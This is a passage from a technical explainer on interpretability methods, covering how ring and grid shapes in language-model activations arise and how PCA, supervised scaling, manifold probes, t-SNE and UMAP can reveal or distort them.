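Arditi names several limits of the neighbour-mixing explanation. A real attention head transforms the previous word's vector before adding it, and a single head can't pass on the whole vector. The random-vector test uses one round of mixing, while the model has 32 layers. He also studied only the four-by-four grid, where copying pairs of words is enough to solve the task.

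The biggest gap in the mixing explanation is timing. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. Averaging doesn't readily explain the delay, because Park and colleagues used a window of at most 50 tokens, so a mean taken after 100 tokens includes about as many activations as one taken after 1,400. If one round of mixing fully explained the grid, the grid should appear soon after the window fills.

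An earlier theory may explain part of the delay. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, studied a simplified transformer in which attention averages over earlier occurrences of the same word, its neighbours and other words. Early in the prompt, these averages depend on a small, uneven sample. They stabilise as the prompt grows, and at position *k* the remaining error is at most proportional to 1/√*k*. Each layer then mixes the previous layer's output.

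Each round of mixing strengthens slow waves relative to faster ones. In the example with seven vectors, a second round raises the circle's share of the variance from 81% to 95%, and with twelve vectors, from 50% to 66%. Yang and colleagues argue that the same process weakens the words' original meanings, which contribute mostly faster waves on the new graph.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the observed grid closely matched their prediction, including its crowded edges. In the theory, the edges are crowded because a random walk visits the words there less often. The kinds of attention in the theory, which also include attention to the first token, accounted for more than 70% of the attention connections they measured in the model. But the theory assumes these attention patterns and doesn't explain how the model comes to attend to neighbours, or why Park and colleagues saw the arrangement change suddenly.

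### Is the grid only a by-product?

Arditi suggests the grid is a by-product of copying, but several experiments indicate that it also affects the model's predictions. Park and colleagues changed an activation's first two principal components to match those of another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. When they changed three components, the rate rose to 68%.

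Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, repeated the experiment and removed the three dimensions that held most of the grid. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random dimensions left it at 89.7%. Ablating the top 32 copying heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing both those heads and the three grid dimensions reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. Ransome concluded that copying heads account for most of the accuracy and that the grid is part of how they produce it.

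This is good evidence that the grid isn't purely a by-product, but it doesn't show that the model uses the grid as a map. The dimensions Ransome removed also distinguish the 16 words from one another. Removing them may make it harder for the model to tell which word it has reached, and removing random dimensions doesn't control for that.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues found a related effect with steering. They subtracted the average activation in ring prompts from the average in grid prompts, then added the result to activations in new ring prompts. At their chosen strength, this recovered 45% of the difference in the model's preference between the two graphs, whereas random directions had almost no effect. The activations therefore contain usable information about which graph is in the prompt. Like Ransome's result, this is consistent with contributions from both copying and a representation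 of the graph.

The model can also go beyond pairs it has seen. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), Hosseini, Li and colleagues used a hidden grid in which each place could produce any of four words. They left some pairs of words out of the walk, but the model still favoured valid neighbours when tested on these pairs. Copying exact pairs can't explain this, but mixing might help explain it, because words from the same place have similar neighbours and could develop similar activations.

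Other tests suggest that the model can do little with the grid beyond continuing the walk. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of geometry in four other open models. These models continued the walk reliably when it was at the start of their own response, but struggled when it was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The class means reflected the graph about equally well in both cases.

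Lepori and colleagues then gave the models examples of a rule, such as moving two places down the grid, and asked them to apply it to a new word. The models reached about 40% accuracy at best on the four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. The activations for the same words also reflected the grid less clearly in the examples than in the walk. Whether a model appears to represent the grid therefore depends on which occurrences of the words a researcher averages.

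### Prompt wording and token position

Weekday activations can form two different rings at different token positions in the same prompt. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the days now followed a shuffled order, then asked questions such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?" For each day, they averaged activations over six wordings and six step counts.

The score for each arrangement compares the distances between class means with the number of steps between days. A score of 1 means that both rank the pairs of days in the same order, and 0 means no relation. At the last token of the prompt, Gemma-31B's class means scored 0.87 for the shuffled order and −0.03 for the calendar order. But at the day's own token, the means still followed the calendar. Two researchers could therefore use the same prompts and correctly report different orders if they took activations at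 different tokens.

Token choice may help explain why Park and colleagues found the calendar ring dominant. They averaged activations at the day tokens, while David and Fomin used the final token. But the prompts also differed, since Park and colleagues gave examples of neighbouring days and David and Fomin stated the new order as a rule. Comparing the two studies can't show how much each difference contributed.

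Some researchers pool activations over all the tokens in a prompt. Attention only moves information forward, so the tokens before the day's name have the same activations whichever day follows, and they cancel out when a researcher compares days within one template. The remaining differences come from the day's name and the tokens after it. In David and Fomin's prompts, pooling would therefore blend the calendar order with the shuffled one.

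The wording of a prompt can affect activations more than the concept does. In one experiment, David and Fomin described a family tree of 31 unrelated nouns and took activations from 36 types of question. The type of question accounted for 97% of the variance in the nouns' positions. After they subtracted each question type's average, the tree's shape was fairly consistent across questions.

If most sentences about Monday share one wording and most sentences about Sunday share another, the gap between their class means may mainly reflect the wording. Gupta and colleagues placed every day in every template, which removes any shift that affects all days equally, but natural text is not balanced this way.

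David and Fomin's prompts also listed the days in their new order, which could allow neighbour mixing. They tested this for the link between the last day and the first. In Gemma-31B, these two days were 2.09 times as far apart as typical neighbours when the prompt gave a plain list. The ratio was 2.19 when the prompt mentioned the two days together without relating them, and 1.09 when it stated that one follows the other. For this link, stating the relation mattered more than placing the names close together. The effect was weaker in Qwen-27B, where the ratios were 1.96, 1.84 and 1.36 in the same order.

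### First tokens and very large activations

A few unusual activations can dominate a PCA plot. Suppose 1,000 activations lie about 1 unit from their centre and one more lies 100 units away. That point accounts for about 91% of the variance. The first component will separate it from everything else, and any ring among the other points will appear in later components.

Averaging doesn't solve this problem. If one of the 20 activations for Monday is 100 units from the others, it moves Monday's class mean by 5 units. The other days could still form a ring, but the ring would be hard to see at the plot's scale.

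The first token of a prompt needs particular care because its activation can be much larger than the rest. Attention heads also often attend to it when no other token is relevant, a pattern called an attention sink, and it can't receive information from any other token. If some templates begin with "Monday" and others mention it later, the activations for "Monday" may fall into two clusters, and the overall mean may lie between them, where there are no activations.

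### What calendar order rules out

If all orders are equally likely, seven weekdays have a 1 in 360 chance of falling in calendar order around a ring, counting any starting point and either direction. For twelve months, the chance is 24 in 12!, or 1 in 19,958,400.

A test that uses approximate distances can be slightly less strict. When David and Fomin scored all 7! = 5,040 orders of the days against one set of activations, 15 tied for the best score. Fourteen of these orders had to tie because they describe the same ring with a different starting point or direction.

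These probabilities are strong evidence against luck, but not against neighbour mixing. Mixing puts the labels in the right order every time, just as a learned concept of the week would, so calendar order can't distinguish the two.

If a text lists the days in order and each day's vector becomes an equal mix of itself and only the previous day's, the vectors again form a perfect circle, which now accounts for 65% of the variance. Weekday names sampled from natural text may include many such lists. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by using prompts that each contained only one day, so their ring must come from what the model learned in training.

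### Looking through many plots

The 1 in 360 figure applies to a single plot that a researcher chose in advance. Engels and colleagues inspected about 500 clusters of features from GPT-2 and 2,000 from Mistral 7B, and one co-author has described looking through thousands of interactive PCA panels. They had also tried grouping features by how often they were active together, but found nothing as interesting.

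Five principal components give ten pairs to plot, and so ten views of the weekday cluster. If the days were in random order in each view, the chance that at least one view would show calendar order is at most 2.8%. Across 500 plots, each with seven labelled points in random order, the chance of finding at least one in the right order would be 75%, and across 2,000 plots it would be 99.6%. These figures greatly overstate the chance of finding a weekday ring by luck, because very few of the clusters concerned weekdays.

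Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the months. Among 25,000 random arrangements of twelve months, the chance of seeing calendar order even once would be about 0.13%. Both rings also appeared in Mistral 7B, which is further evidence against luck because the researchers already knew which shapes to look for.

It is harder to correct for the other patterns that would have seemed worth reporting. The co-author listed about a dozen potentially interesting GPT-2 clusters, including amounts of money, "left" against "right", and a possible circle for the year within a century. Nobody fixed in advance which concepts or shapes would count, so there is no exact number of comparisons to correct for.

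Researchers also choose layers and components. Park and colleagues showed the grid at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B but the weekday rings at layer 21, and for a smaller Llama model they found the ring of unrelated words in the second and third components. Such choices may be reasonable, but each gives researchers another chance to find a clear picture. David and Fomin used a point three quarters of the way through every model and also reported results for all layers. In Gemma-31B, the shuffled week scored 0.86 at that point and 0.88 at the best layer, so the layer made little difference.

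## How can PCA miss a real curve?

PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. This ranking doesn't depend on which concept a researcher is looking for, so a ring can exist in the activations and still be missing from the first two or three components.

Suppose weekday activations lie on a circle of radius 1, so that the circle's two directions have a variance of 0.5 each. Suppose the activations also vary with sentence length, topic and token position, each along its own perpendicular direction with a variance of 1. These three directions become the first three components, and the circle lies in the fourth and fifth. A researcher who plots only the first three will not see the circle.

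PCA also makes its components perpendicular, but the directions for two concepts may not be, so a component can mix the two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists this among PCA's limits. It also reports that PCA did worse than most other methods in a recent benchmark on detecting concepts and steering models.

### What fills the first components

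The activations at first tokens and a few others are unusually large because a few of their coordinates have extreme values, known as massive activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of these values on PCA in ten language models, using Wikipedia text. At the middle layer, the first principal component accounted for between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance, with GPT-2 at 97%.

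Leaving out the first token solves the problem in some models but not in others. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7%.

When one component holds nearly all of a model's activation variance, explained variance is a poor guide to whether a concept has been captured. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. The variance outside that component is only about 0.11% of the total. A ring that made up half of it would account for less than 0.06% of the total, so a PCA plot could explain 99.9% of the variance without showing the ring.

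If only one component has more variance than a ring, plotting the second and third components may reveal the ring. Engels and colleagues found the ring of weekdays this way, but they had already removed much of the unrelated variation by using only weekday features. A ring is harder to find when several unrelated directions have more variance than it does.

Variation in the vectors' lengths can have a similar effect. If activations point in roughly the same direction but their lengths have a standard deviation of 10, the variance along that direction is about 100, or 200 times the variance along each axis of a circle of radius 1. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) scaled every vector to length 1 so that the first token's extreme length wouldn't obscure other patterns, then plotted all 15 pairs of the first six components. But scaling can also bend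 a shape. It moves points on a straight line that misses the origin onto an arc of a circle.

Other components reflect where a token is or how the model phrases its answer. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) reports that, in image models that learn by filling in hidden patches, several leading components depend strongly on a patch's position. If a component's average value varies with position but hardly changes from image to image, it probably carries little information about what the image shows.

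*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar case in a language model. When researchers removed the top component at layer 12 of LLaMA-7B-Chat, the model dropped its usual response format and answered directly, but 87% of its responses kept the same meaning.

These problems mainly affect plots of individual activations. Class means from balanced templates cancel any shift common to all days, but not differences in length or position between the days themselves.

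### Do concepts lie in low-variance directions?

Even if large components often carry irrelevant information, that doesn't necessarily mean concepts lie in the small ones. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reports that concepts lie mainly in low-variance directions and that grammar favours high-variance ones, but it measures the variance of the unembedding matrix, which turns a final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. PCA on activations uses the variance of the activations, which may rank the same directions differently. The paper acknowledges this in its limitations.

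One study tested 27 contrasts, such as male and female or present and past tense, in 17 models. For each contrast, it averaged the differences between the activations of paired words. It then added the unembedding matrix's principal directions one at a time, from largest variance to smallest, until they captured half of the average difference's squared length. By then, the directions covered an average of 93% of the matrix's variance, compared with 76% for random vectors.

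The gap was clear in 14 of the models. In Llama-3.2-3B, both figures were 77%. In Llama-3.2-1B, the concepts were slightly closer to the high-variance end than random vectors were, and in OLMoE-1B-7B they were closer by a larger margin, at 62% against 74%.

The evidence for a division between meaning and grammar is weaker. Sixteen of the 27 contrasts concern grammar, including verb endings. Acharya and colleagues found no significant difference between verb endings and semantic contrasts. They also trained classifiers to recognize parts of speech from either the top or the bottom tenth of the directions. The top-tenth classifiers were more accurate in six of eight models, by at most 5.2 percentage points, and the bottom-tenth classifiers were slightly more accurate in the other two, both Qwen 2.5 models. Classifiers that used the whole activation were far more accurate than either.

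Researchers therefore can't assume that a concept will appear in the first components of a PCA, or that it will appear in the last, so they need a method that looks for the concept directly.

### A curve folded into three dimensions

Even when PCA puts a curve in the leading components, the curve may need more dimensions than a three-dimensional plot can show. Suppose the months lie on a closed curve that combines three circles in perpendicular planes, with radii 1, 1.2 and 0.8. Over a year, the curve goes around the first circle once, the second twice and the third three times. It spans six dimensions and never crosses itself.

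The circle of radius 1.2 has the most variance, so the first two principal components show that circle. The curve goes around it twice, so months half a year apart, such as January and July, land on the same point. The third component is one direction in the plane of the circle of radius 1. It separates most of these pairs, but the curve still crosses itself once, perhaps where April lands on October. In the full space, April and October are 2.56 apart, farther than adjacent months, which are 1.73 apart. The three components hold only 63% of the variance, so the crossing may not be real.

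Plotting the wrong pair of components can fold an open curve in the same way. If the years from 1700 to 2020 follow the half-waves that PCA produces for an ordered sequence, a plot of the second and third components puts 1753 and 1967 at the same point, even though the first component separates them.

The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a real example. They form a helix in the first three principal components, but Gurnee and colleagues found a more complicated twist in the next three. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested an idealized helix against another model's average activations for counts from 20 to 300. The helix explained only 18% of the variation, and 34% in a version of the model fine-tuned towards that shape. It fitted much better over a shorter range of counts.

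A good linear prediction can be misleading too. Gurnee and colleagues predicted the character count from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates with an *R*² of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect prediction. A linear prediction can be this accurate even when the counts lie along a curve. For example, height along the axis of a helix perfectly predicts position on the curve, but doesn't capture the turns around the axis.

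### Testing a shape chosen in advance

Supervised methods use the concept's labels to choose the directions, so a large but irrelevant component doesn't automatically take over the plot. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, introduced a method for testing whether activations fit a particular shape. For calendar dates and a circle, it works as follows:

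1. Give each date a label *y* between 0 and 1, according to its position in the year.
2. Calculate how far apart each pair of dates should be. On a circle of radius 1, the distance is 2 sin(π · min(*δ*, 1 − *δ*)), where *δ* is the difference between the two labels.
3. Turn these distances into target coordinates. Squaring the distances, subtracting the row and column averages and multiplying by −½ gives the Gram matrix of the ideal points. Its leading eigenvectors give their coordinates, as in PCA.
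4. Use linear regression to find the weights *W* that best map the activations onto the target coordinates, with a small penalty on large weights.
5. Apply *W* to activations that the regression has not seen, and compare the distances between them with the ideal distances.

The measure of error is called stress:

*S* = Σ (projected distance − ideal distance)² / Σ (ideal distance)².

Tiblias and colleagues report −log *S*, so a higher score means a better fit. They repeat the procedure for other shapes, including a line, a semicircle, a line with logarithmic spacing and a set of equidistant clusters, and compare the scores.

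In prompts about time, such as three sentences giving people's birthdays followed by "The oldest is", activations at the last token generally fitted a circle best for dates and a logarithmic line best for durations. When the task was to identify who had done something in a particular season, the activations for the same dates fitted four clusters best.

The scores for different shapes are often close. For dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the circle scored 2.27, the semicircle 2.15 and the straight line 1.85. Tiblias and colleagues used repeated resampling to show that the circle's lead was consistent, though it was small. The method also can't find a shape that researchers didn't include among the candidates.

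A task that sorted dates into warm and cold months had only two labels. Any two points fit a line, a semicircle or a pair of clusters equally well, so all three shapes got identical scores. For durations, Tiblias and colleagues caution that they chose logarithmically spaced labels, so the logarithmic line may partly reflect their data set.

### Learning the shape from the labels

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require specifying a shape in advance. The method assumes each activation is the sum of a part that depends on the concept's value *z* and a part that depends on everything else in the text.

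The method, called the Manifold Probe, first looks for a function *f*₁(*z*) that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates can predict. If *z* is a year, *f*₁ could rise steadily with time or peak in the 1970s. The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise a constant function would be the easiest to predict. The method also penalizes very large weights and functions that bend sharply.

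The probe then looks for a second function that is uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on. For each function, another regression finds the direction **u** in which the activations change as the function's value changes. Adding these together gives the curve:

*φ*(*z*) = **u**₁*f*₁(*z*) + **u**₂*f*₂(*z*) + … + **u**_d*f*_d(*z*).

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7B, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. He fitted it to half of the titles and tested it on the rest. The most predictable function was close to the year itself, but others were predictable too, and a single direction for "year" would not have captured them. After he rotated the first five functions so that each covered a limited period, they roughly separated the decades, with *R*² values between 0.34 and 0.44 on the test titles.

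The probe's penalty favours smooth functions, so some of the smoothness of the final curve comes from the method. The probe also assumes that the year is independent of everything else in the activation. If genres changed over the decades, the curve could include differences between genres as well as between years, and testing on new titles from the same collection wouldn't reveal this.

Modell notes that the probe may need tens of thousands of examples for the largest models. When fewer are available, he suggests reducing the activations with PCA first, but PCA might discard the directions the probe is meant to find.

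### A circle in any order

A supervised projection can draw a perfect circle even if the activations contain no circle. Seven equidistant days can be drawn as a ring in any order, and the same method works for almost any seven points, because a linear map can send seven points in general position to any seven positions in a plane. The fit is exact in every case, so a good fit to the points used in the regression is not evidence that the activations contain a circle.

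Adding examples doesn't solve the problem if the activations still have more dimensions than there are examples. Tiblias and colleagues used up to 500 activations for each model and task, but each activation in Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 dimensions. Without the small penalty, the regression could fit random labels for all 500 activations perfectly.

They therefore used cross-validation. They split the activations into groups, fitted the projection to all but one group, measured the stress on the group left out, and repeated this until each group had been left out once. As a control, they repeated the test with shuffled labels. The table shows −log *S* for the best shape with the real labels, followed by the score with shuffled labels.

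| Task | Best shape | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Circle | 1.93 / 1.00 | 2.93 / 0.86 | 2.37 / 0.81 |
| Seasons | Clusters | 5.51 / 1.00 | 8.16 / 0.96 | 7.17 / 0.86 |
| Durations | Logarithmic line | 3.00 / 0.51 | 2.60 / 0.52 | 2.50 / 0.45 |
| Historical events | Semicircle | 1.97 / 0.72 | 1.54 / 0.74 | 1.65 / 0.48 |
| Time of day | Circle (semicircle in Gemma) | 1.21 / 0.99 | 1.04 / 0.98 | 1.15 / 0.68 |

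Shuffling the labels lowers the scores sharply for most tasks, so the method doesn't fit new activations well with just any labels. Time of day is an exception. In Qwen, shuffling lowered the score by only 0.07, so the original score is little evidence of a circle. Tiblias and colleagues found a clear circle at the token for the clock time. They suggest that the result was poor at the end of the prompt because the prompt contained two clock times, which may have interfered with each other.

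The shuffled scores don't fall to zero because unrelated points can still be about the right distance apart on average. If the projected points formed a random, bell-shaped cloud of the best possible size, the stress for a circle would be 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, which corresponds to a score of 1.01. A circle that scores close to 1 therefore fits no better than noise.

The control also does not show whether the order of the labels matters. Renaming the four seasons consistently would not change the score for clusters, because all the clusters are equally far apart. The score for seasons dropped sharply, so the shuffling must have given random labels to individual examples. This breaks every link between an activation and its date, including any that only distinguishes dates without ordering them.

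Suppose a researcher arranges the weekdays on a circle in a scrambled order but labels every Monday the same way. If the model separates the seven days clearly, a new Monday will land near the old ones, so the scrambled circle will fit unseen prompts well. Cross-validation over prompts would support a false order. Calendar dates are less exposed to this problem because, with only 500 examples for 365 dates, some test dates will not have appeared in the training group.

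For weekdays, a stricter test is to fit the projection to six days and see where it places the seventh. The earlier example had seven points on a circle of radius 1, each with a private component of length *b*. If the projection uses the smallest weights that fit the other six days exactly, then when *b* = 1 the missing day lands in the right direction, at 65% of the correct distance from the centre. When *b* = 3, it lands at only 7% of that distance, although a PCA plot of all seven points would still show a regular heptagon. If the days are equidistant and have no order, the missing day lands slightly on the wrong side of the centre, whichever order the researcher chose for the circle.

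## When do t-SNE and UMAP mislead?

t-SNE and UMAP can avoid the folds that PCA puts in a curve, because they place each point freely on the page instead of projecting the data. The cost is that distances, densities and gaps in the plot often don't match those among the activations.

### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, first turns distances into probabilities. For each activation *i*, it gives every other activation *j* a probability that falls with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve:

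*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−‖**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ‖² / 2*σ*ᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖**x**ᵢ − **x**ₖ‖² / 2*σ*ᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all activations except *i*.

The researcher chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. t-SNE then adjusts each point's width *σ*ᵢ until the entropy of that point's probabilities equals log₂ of the perplexity. This makes the curves wider in sparse regions than in crowded ones, so a t-SNE plot is a poor guide to density. Finally, the algorithm adds the two probabilities for each pair of points and divides by 2*n*, where *n* is the number of points, to get a single value *p*ᵢⱼ.

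For points in the plot, t-SNE uses a different curve. It computes 1/(1 + ‖**y**ᵢ − **y**ⱼ‖²) for each pair and divides by the sum over all pairs to get the similarity *q*ᵢⱼ. This curve has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls slowly at large distances. Because two dimensions have far less room than thousands, the heavy tail helps by letting t-SNE place moderately distant points further apart.

t-SNE then moves the plotted points to reduce the divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

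KL = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ).

Separating two true neighbours increases the loss much more than placing two unrelated points close together, because *p*ᵢⱼ is large and *q*ᵢⱼ is small for the separated neighbours. The optimisation stops at a local minimum, which depends on where the points started.

### How UMAP places the points

*UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) starts by building a graph that links each point to its *k* nearest neighbours, where *k* is the n_neighbors setting. The link from *i* to *j* has the weight exp(−(*d*ᵢⱼ − *ρ*ᵢ)/*σ*ᵢ). Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the points, *ρ*ᵢ is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour, and *σ*ᵢ scales the distances so that the weights of the links from *i* add up to log₂ *k*. The link from a point to its nearest neighbour therefore always has a weight of 1, however far apart they are.

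UMAP then pulls linked points together on the page. Each time it pulls on a link, it also pushes one end away from a few randomly chosen points, because calculating the push between every pair would take too long.

This shortcut makes the repulsion much weaker than the published formula implies. The formula gives the repulsion between two unlinked points a weight of 1. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, calculated that the average weight is actually about *m* log₂(*k*)/*n*, where *m* is the number of random points per pull, *k* is the number of neighbours and *n* is the total number of points. With 10,000 points, 15 neighbours and five random points per pull, the average weight is about 0.002.

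Damrich and Hamprecht ran UMAP on 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat ring with a visible width. The data was already two-dimensional, and they used the original positions as the starting layout for a two-dimensional plot. UMAP still shrank the ring's width until it looked almost like a line. A thin ring in a UMAP plot is therefore not evidence that activations lie close to a curve.

They also found that a UMAP plot depends mostly on which points are linked and little on the weights of the links. When they inverted the weights in a data set of worm cells, the plot kept much the same shape.

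### What the settings do to a ring, a line and a cloud

The number of neighbours can affect whether a ring looks closed. Suppose many points are evenly spaced around a circle, except for a gap ten spacings wide. If n_neighbors is 5, no point has a neighbour across the gap, so the neighbour graph is an open line. If it is 15, links cross the gap and the graph becomes a ring. In a straight line of points, a gap of the same width splits the graph in two when n_neighbors is 5 but not when it is 15.

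Even in a uniform cloud, chance puts some points closer together than others. A small value of UMAP's n_neighbors preserves these differences and can break the cloud into clumps, while a larger value averages them out. Perplexity has a similar role in t-SNE.

The n_neighbors setting also matters when activations have class labels. Suppose a researcher plots 20 activations for each of the seven weekdays, and each activation is closer to the others for its own day than to any for another day. With n_neighbors at 15, every link joins two activations for the same day. The graph splits into seven separate pieces, so any order among them in the plot must come from the starting layout. With n_neighbors at 30, each activation has at least ten links to other days, so calendar order can affect the final plot.

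The second main setting, min_dist, controls how closely UMAP packs points in the plot but doesn't affect the graph. A low value makes a ring or a line look thin and a cloud look like dense clumps. A higher value thickens the ring or line and spreads out the clumps, without adding any information about the activations.

The shape in a plot can come from the starting layout. By default, UMAP starts from a spectral layout, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph's links. For an evenly sampled ring, the first two useful eigenvectors are a sine and a cosine, so the points start on a circle. For a line, they are the same half-waves that PCA produces for an open sequence, so even a straight line starts as an arch. For a uniform cloud, they are slow waves across the cloud, which keep its opposite sides apart. UMAP's final plots also stay closer to such layouts than t-SNE's do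 because of UMAP's weak repulsion, according to *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020).

With a random start, neighbours can gather into short stretches before the whole shape forms. A ring or line may then end up broken or crossed, and parts of a cloud may swap places. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, found that with random starts, the arrangement of t-SNE clusters often depends strongly on the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices. Starting from a PCA plot preserved more of the large-scale structure without worsening the final fit. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* reports that UMAP and t-SNE perform similarly from the same starting layout, although UMAP has a reputation for showing large-scale structure better.

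Even a good starting layout doesn't guarantee a faithful plot. In *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that t-SNE and UMAP separated connected parts of a three-dimensional mammoth model into false clusters.

### Why weak and strong clusters can look the same

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a t-SNE plot can't show how well separated the original clusters are. The proof uses two changes to the data that leave every neighbour probability the same.

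The first change adds a constant *C* to the squared distance between every pair of points. This multiplies the numerator of *p*(*j*|*i*) and every term in its denominator by exp(−*C*/2*σ*ᵢ²), so the factor cancels. The probabilities and their entropy don't change, so t-SNE sets the same widths as before.

The second change multiplies all the squared distances by a constant. t-SNE multiplies each *σ*ᵢ² by the same constant to reach the chosen perplexity, so the probabilities again stay the same. A researcher can therefore make any set of points almost equidistant without changing its t-SNE plot, by shrinking all the squared distances and then adding a constant.

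Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 unit apart and points in different clusters are 5 units apart. Multiplying the squared distances by 0.01 and adding 1 changes them to 1.005 and 1.118 after taking square roots. The silhouette score, a common measure of clustering, compares a point's average distance to its own cluster, *a*, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, *b*. When *b* is larger, the score is (*b* − *a*)/*b*. In this example, the score falls from 0.80 to 0.10, but t-SNE's input probabilities stay exactly the same.

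Bergam and colleagues showed that t-SNE can produce the same plots for data sets with strong and weak clusters. For any data set with a well-defined silhouette score and at least two points per cluster, and any fraction *ε* between 0 and 1, there is another data set with *ε* times the score and the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. They built such a counterpart for measurements from 2,638 blood cells. The two plots were hard to tell apart, although the counterpart's clusters were much weaker.

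The impostor dataset keeps the order of the distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbour as in the original data. The plot therefore has some basis in the data, but it exaggerates differences that may be very small.

Small differences in the data can also produce completely different plots. When Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by at most about 1%, t-SNE drew very different shapes depending on the change. In theory, any plot that t-SNE can produce can come from data arbitrarily close to equidistant.

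### Why this matters for activations

If each activation has independent noise of equal size in all 4,096 dimensions, the noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. The amount varies by only about 2% between pairs. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the effect is weaker, but it can still be large.

In the earlier example of seven points on a circle, the private components add exactly 2*b*² to every squared distance. t-SNE therefore gives the same plots for every value of *b*. The explained variance of a PCA plot would show the difference, but t-SNE has no equivalent measure.

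An exact impostor for *n* points may need as many as *n* − 1 dimensions, so 4,096-dimensional activations have enough dimensions for one whenever the data set has at most 4,097 points. Many studies of weekdays and months use data sets this small.

This property of t-SNE can also be useful. Bergam and colleagues plotted points from two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The points became closer to equidistant as the dimension grew, but the clusters remained visible in the plots. This may help a researcher who only wants to know whether there are groups, but finding out how distinct they are requires measuring distances in the original space.

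Researchers often use PCA to reduce the data to a few dozen dimensions before applying t-SNE. The plots are then no longer identical, because PCA doesn't fully preserve the added distances. But Bergam and colleagues still found data sets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores.

UMAP behaves similarly, though not identically. Rescaling the squared distances and adding a constant doesn't change which neighbours are nearest, so UMAP's graph has the same links with different weights. In the test on blood cells, UMAP drew similar clusters for the real data and the impostor but put them in different positions.

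### Hidden outliers and crowded centres

t-SNE also hides how extreme an outlier is. A point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 even if its nearest neighbour is very far away, so t-SNE always pulls the point towards some of the others. Bergam and colleagues proved that in a large data set, the gap between an outlier and the other plotted points is at most about 3.27 times the diameter of those points. (If that diameter is less than 1, the limit is 3.27 units.) In their experiments, the ratio was seldom above 0.2.

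In a sample of 5,050 financial records, including 50 from fraudulent users, PCA kept most of the fraudulent users apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the rest. A t-SNE plot of a language model's activations might similarly show the very large activation of a first token at the edge of an ordinary cluster.

A point in the middle of the data can distort a plot more than a distant one. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one more at their average. The clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot but not from the PCA plot. In so many dimensions, the points lie about 1.4 times as far from one another as from the average, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. A researcher who adds the average activation to a t-SNE plot as a reference point could cause the same problem. A single central point had less effect on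 UMAP, but several could change its clusters considerably.

The same contrast appeared in vectors that the language model RoBERTa produced for 2,225 BBC news articles. Adding 220 points between the clusters halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot, while adding 1,100 distant outliers left the clusters intact.

### When a stable plot shows noise

*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) shows why a pattern that persists when t-SNE or UMAP is rerun with different random seeds isn't necessarily trustworthy, although this is a common test. The researchers ran UMAP with its default settings up to 1,000 times on each of 31 data sets, aligned each plot with the first one, and measured how far the points had moved.

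Some plots changed substantially from run to run. In a data set of circles in three dimensions, the number of apparent clusters and outliers varied, so two researchers with the same data and settings could report different numbers of clusters.

Points from a three-dimensional Gaussian cloud gave the opposite result. The median of 1,000 aligned plots was almost identical to a single plot, but both contained dense and sparse patches that the underlying distribution doesn't have. This is probably because changing the seed doesn't change the data, so UMAP builds essentially the same neighbour graph in every run, including links that reflect chance differences in the sample.

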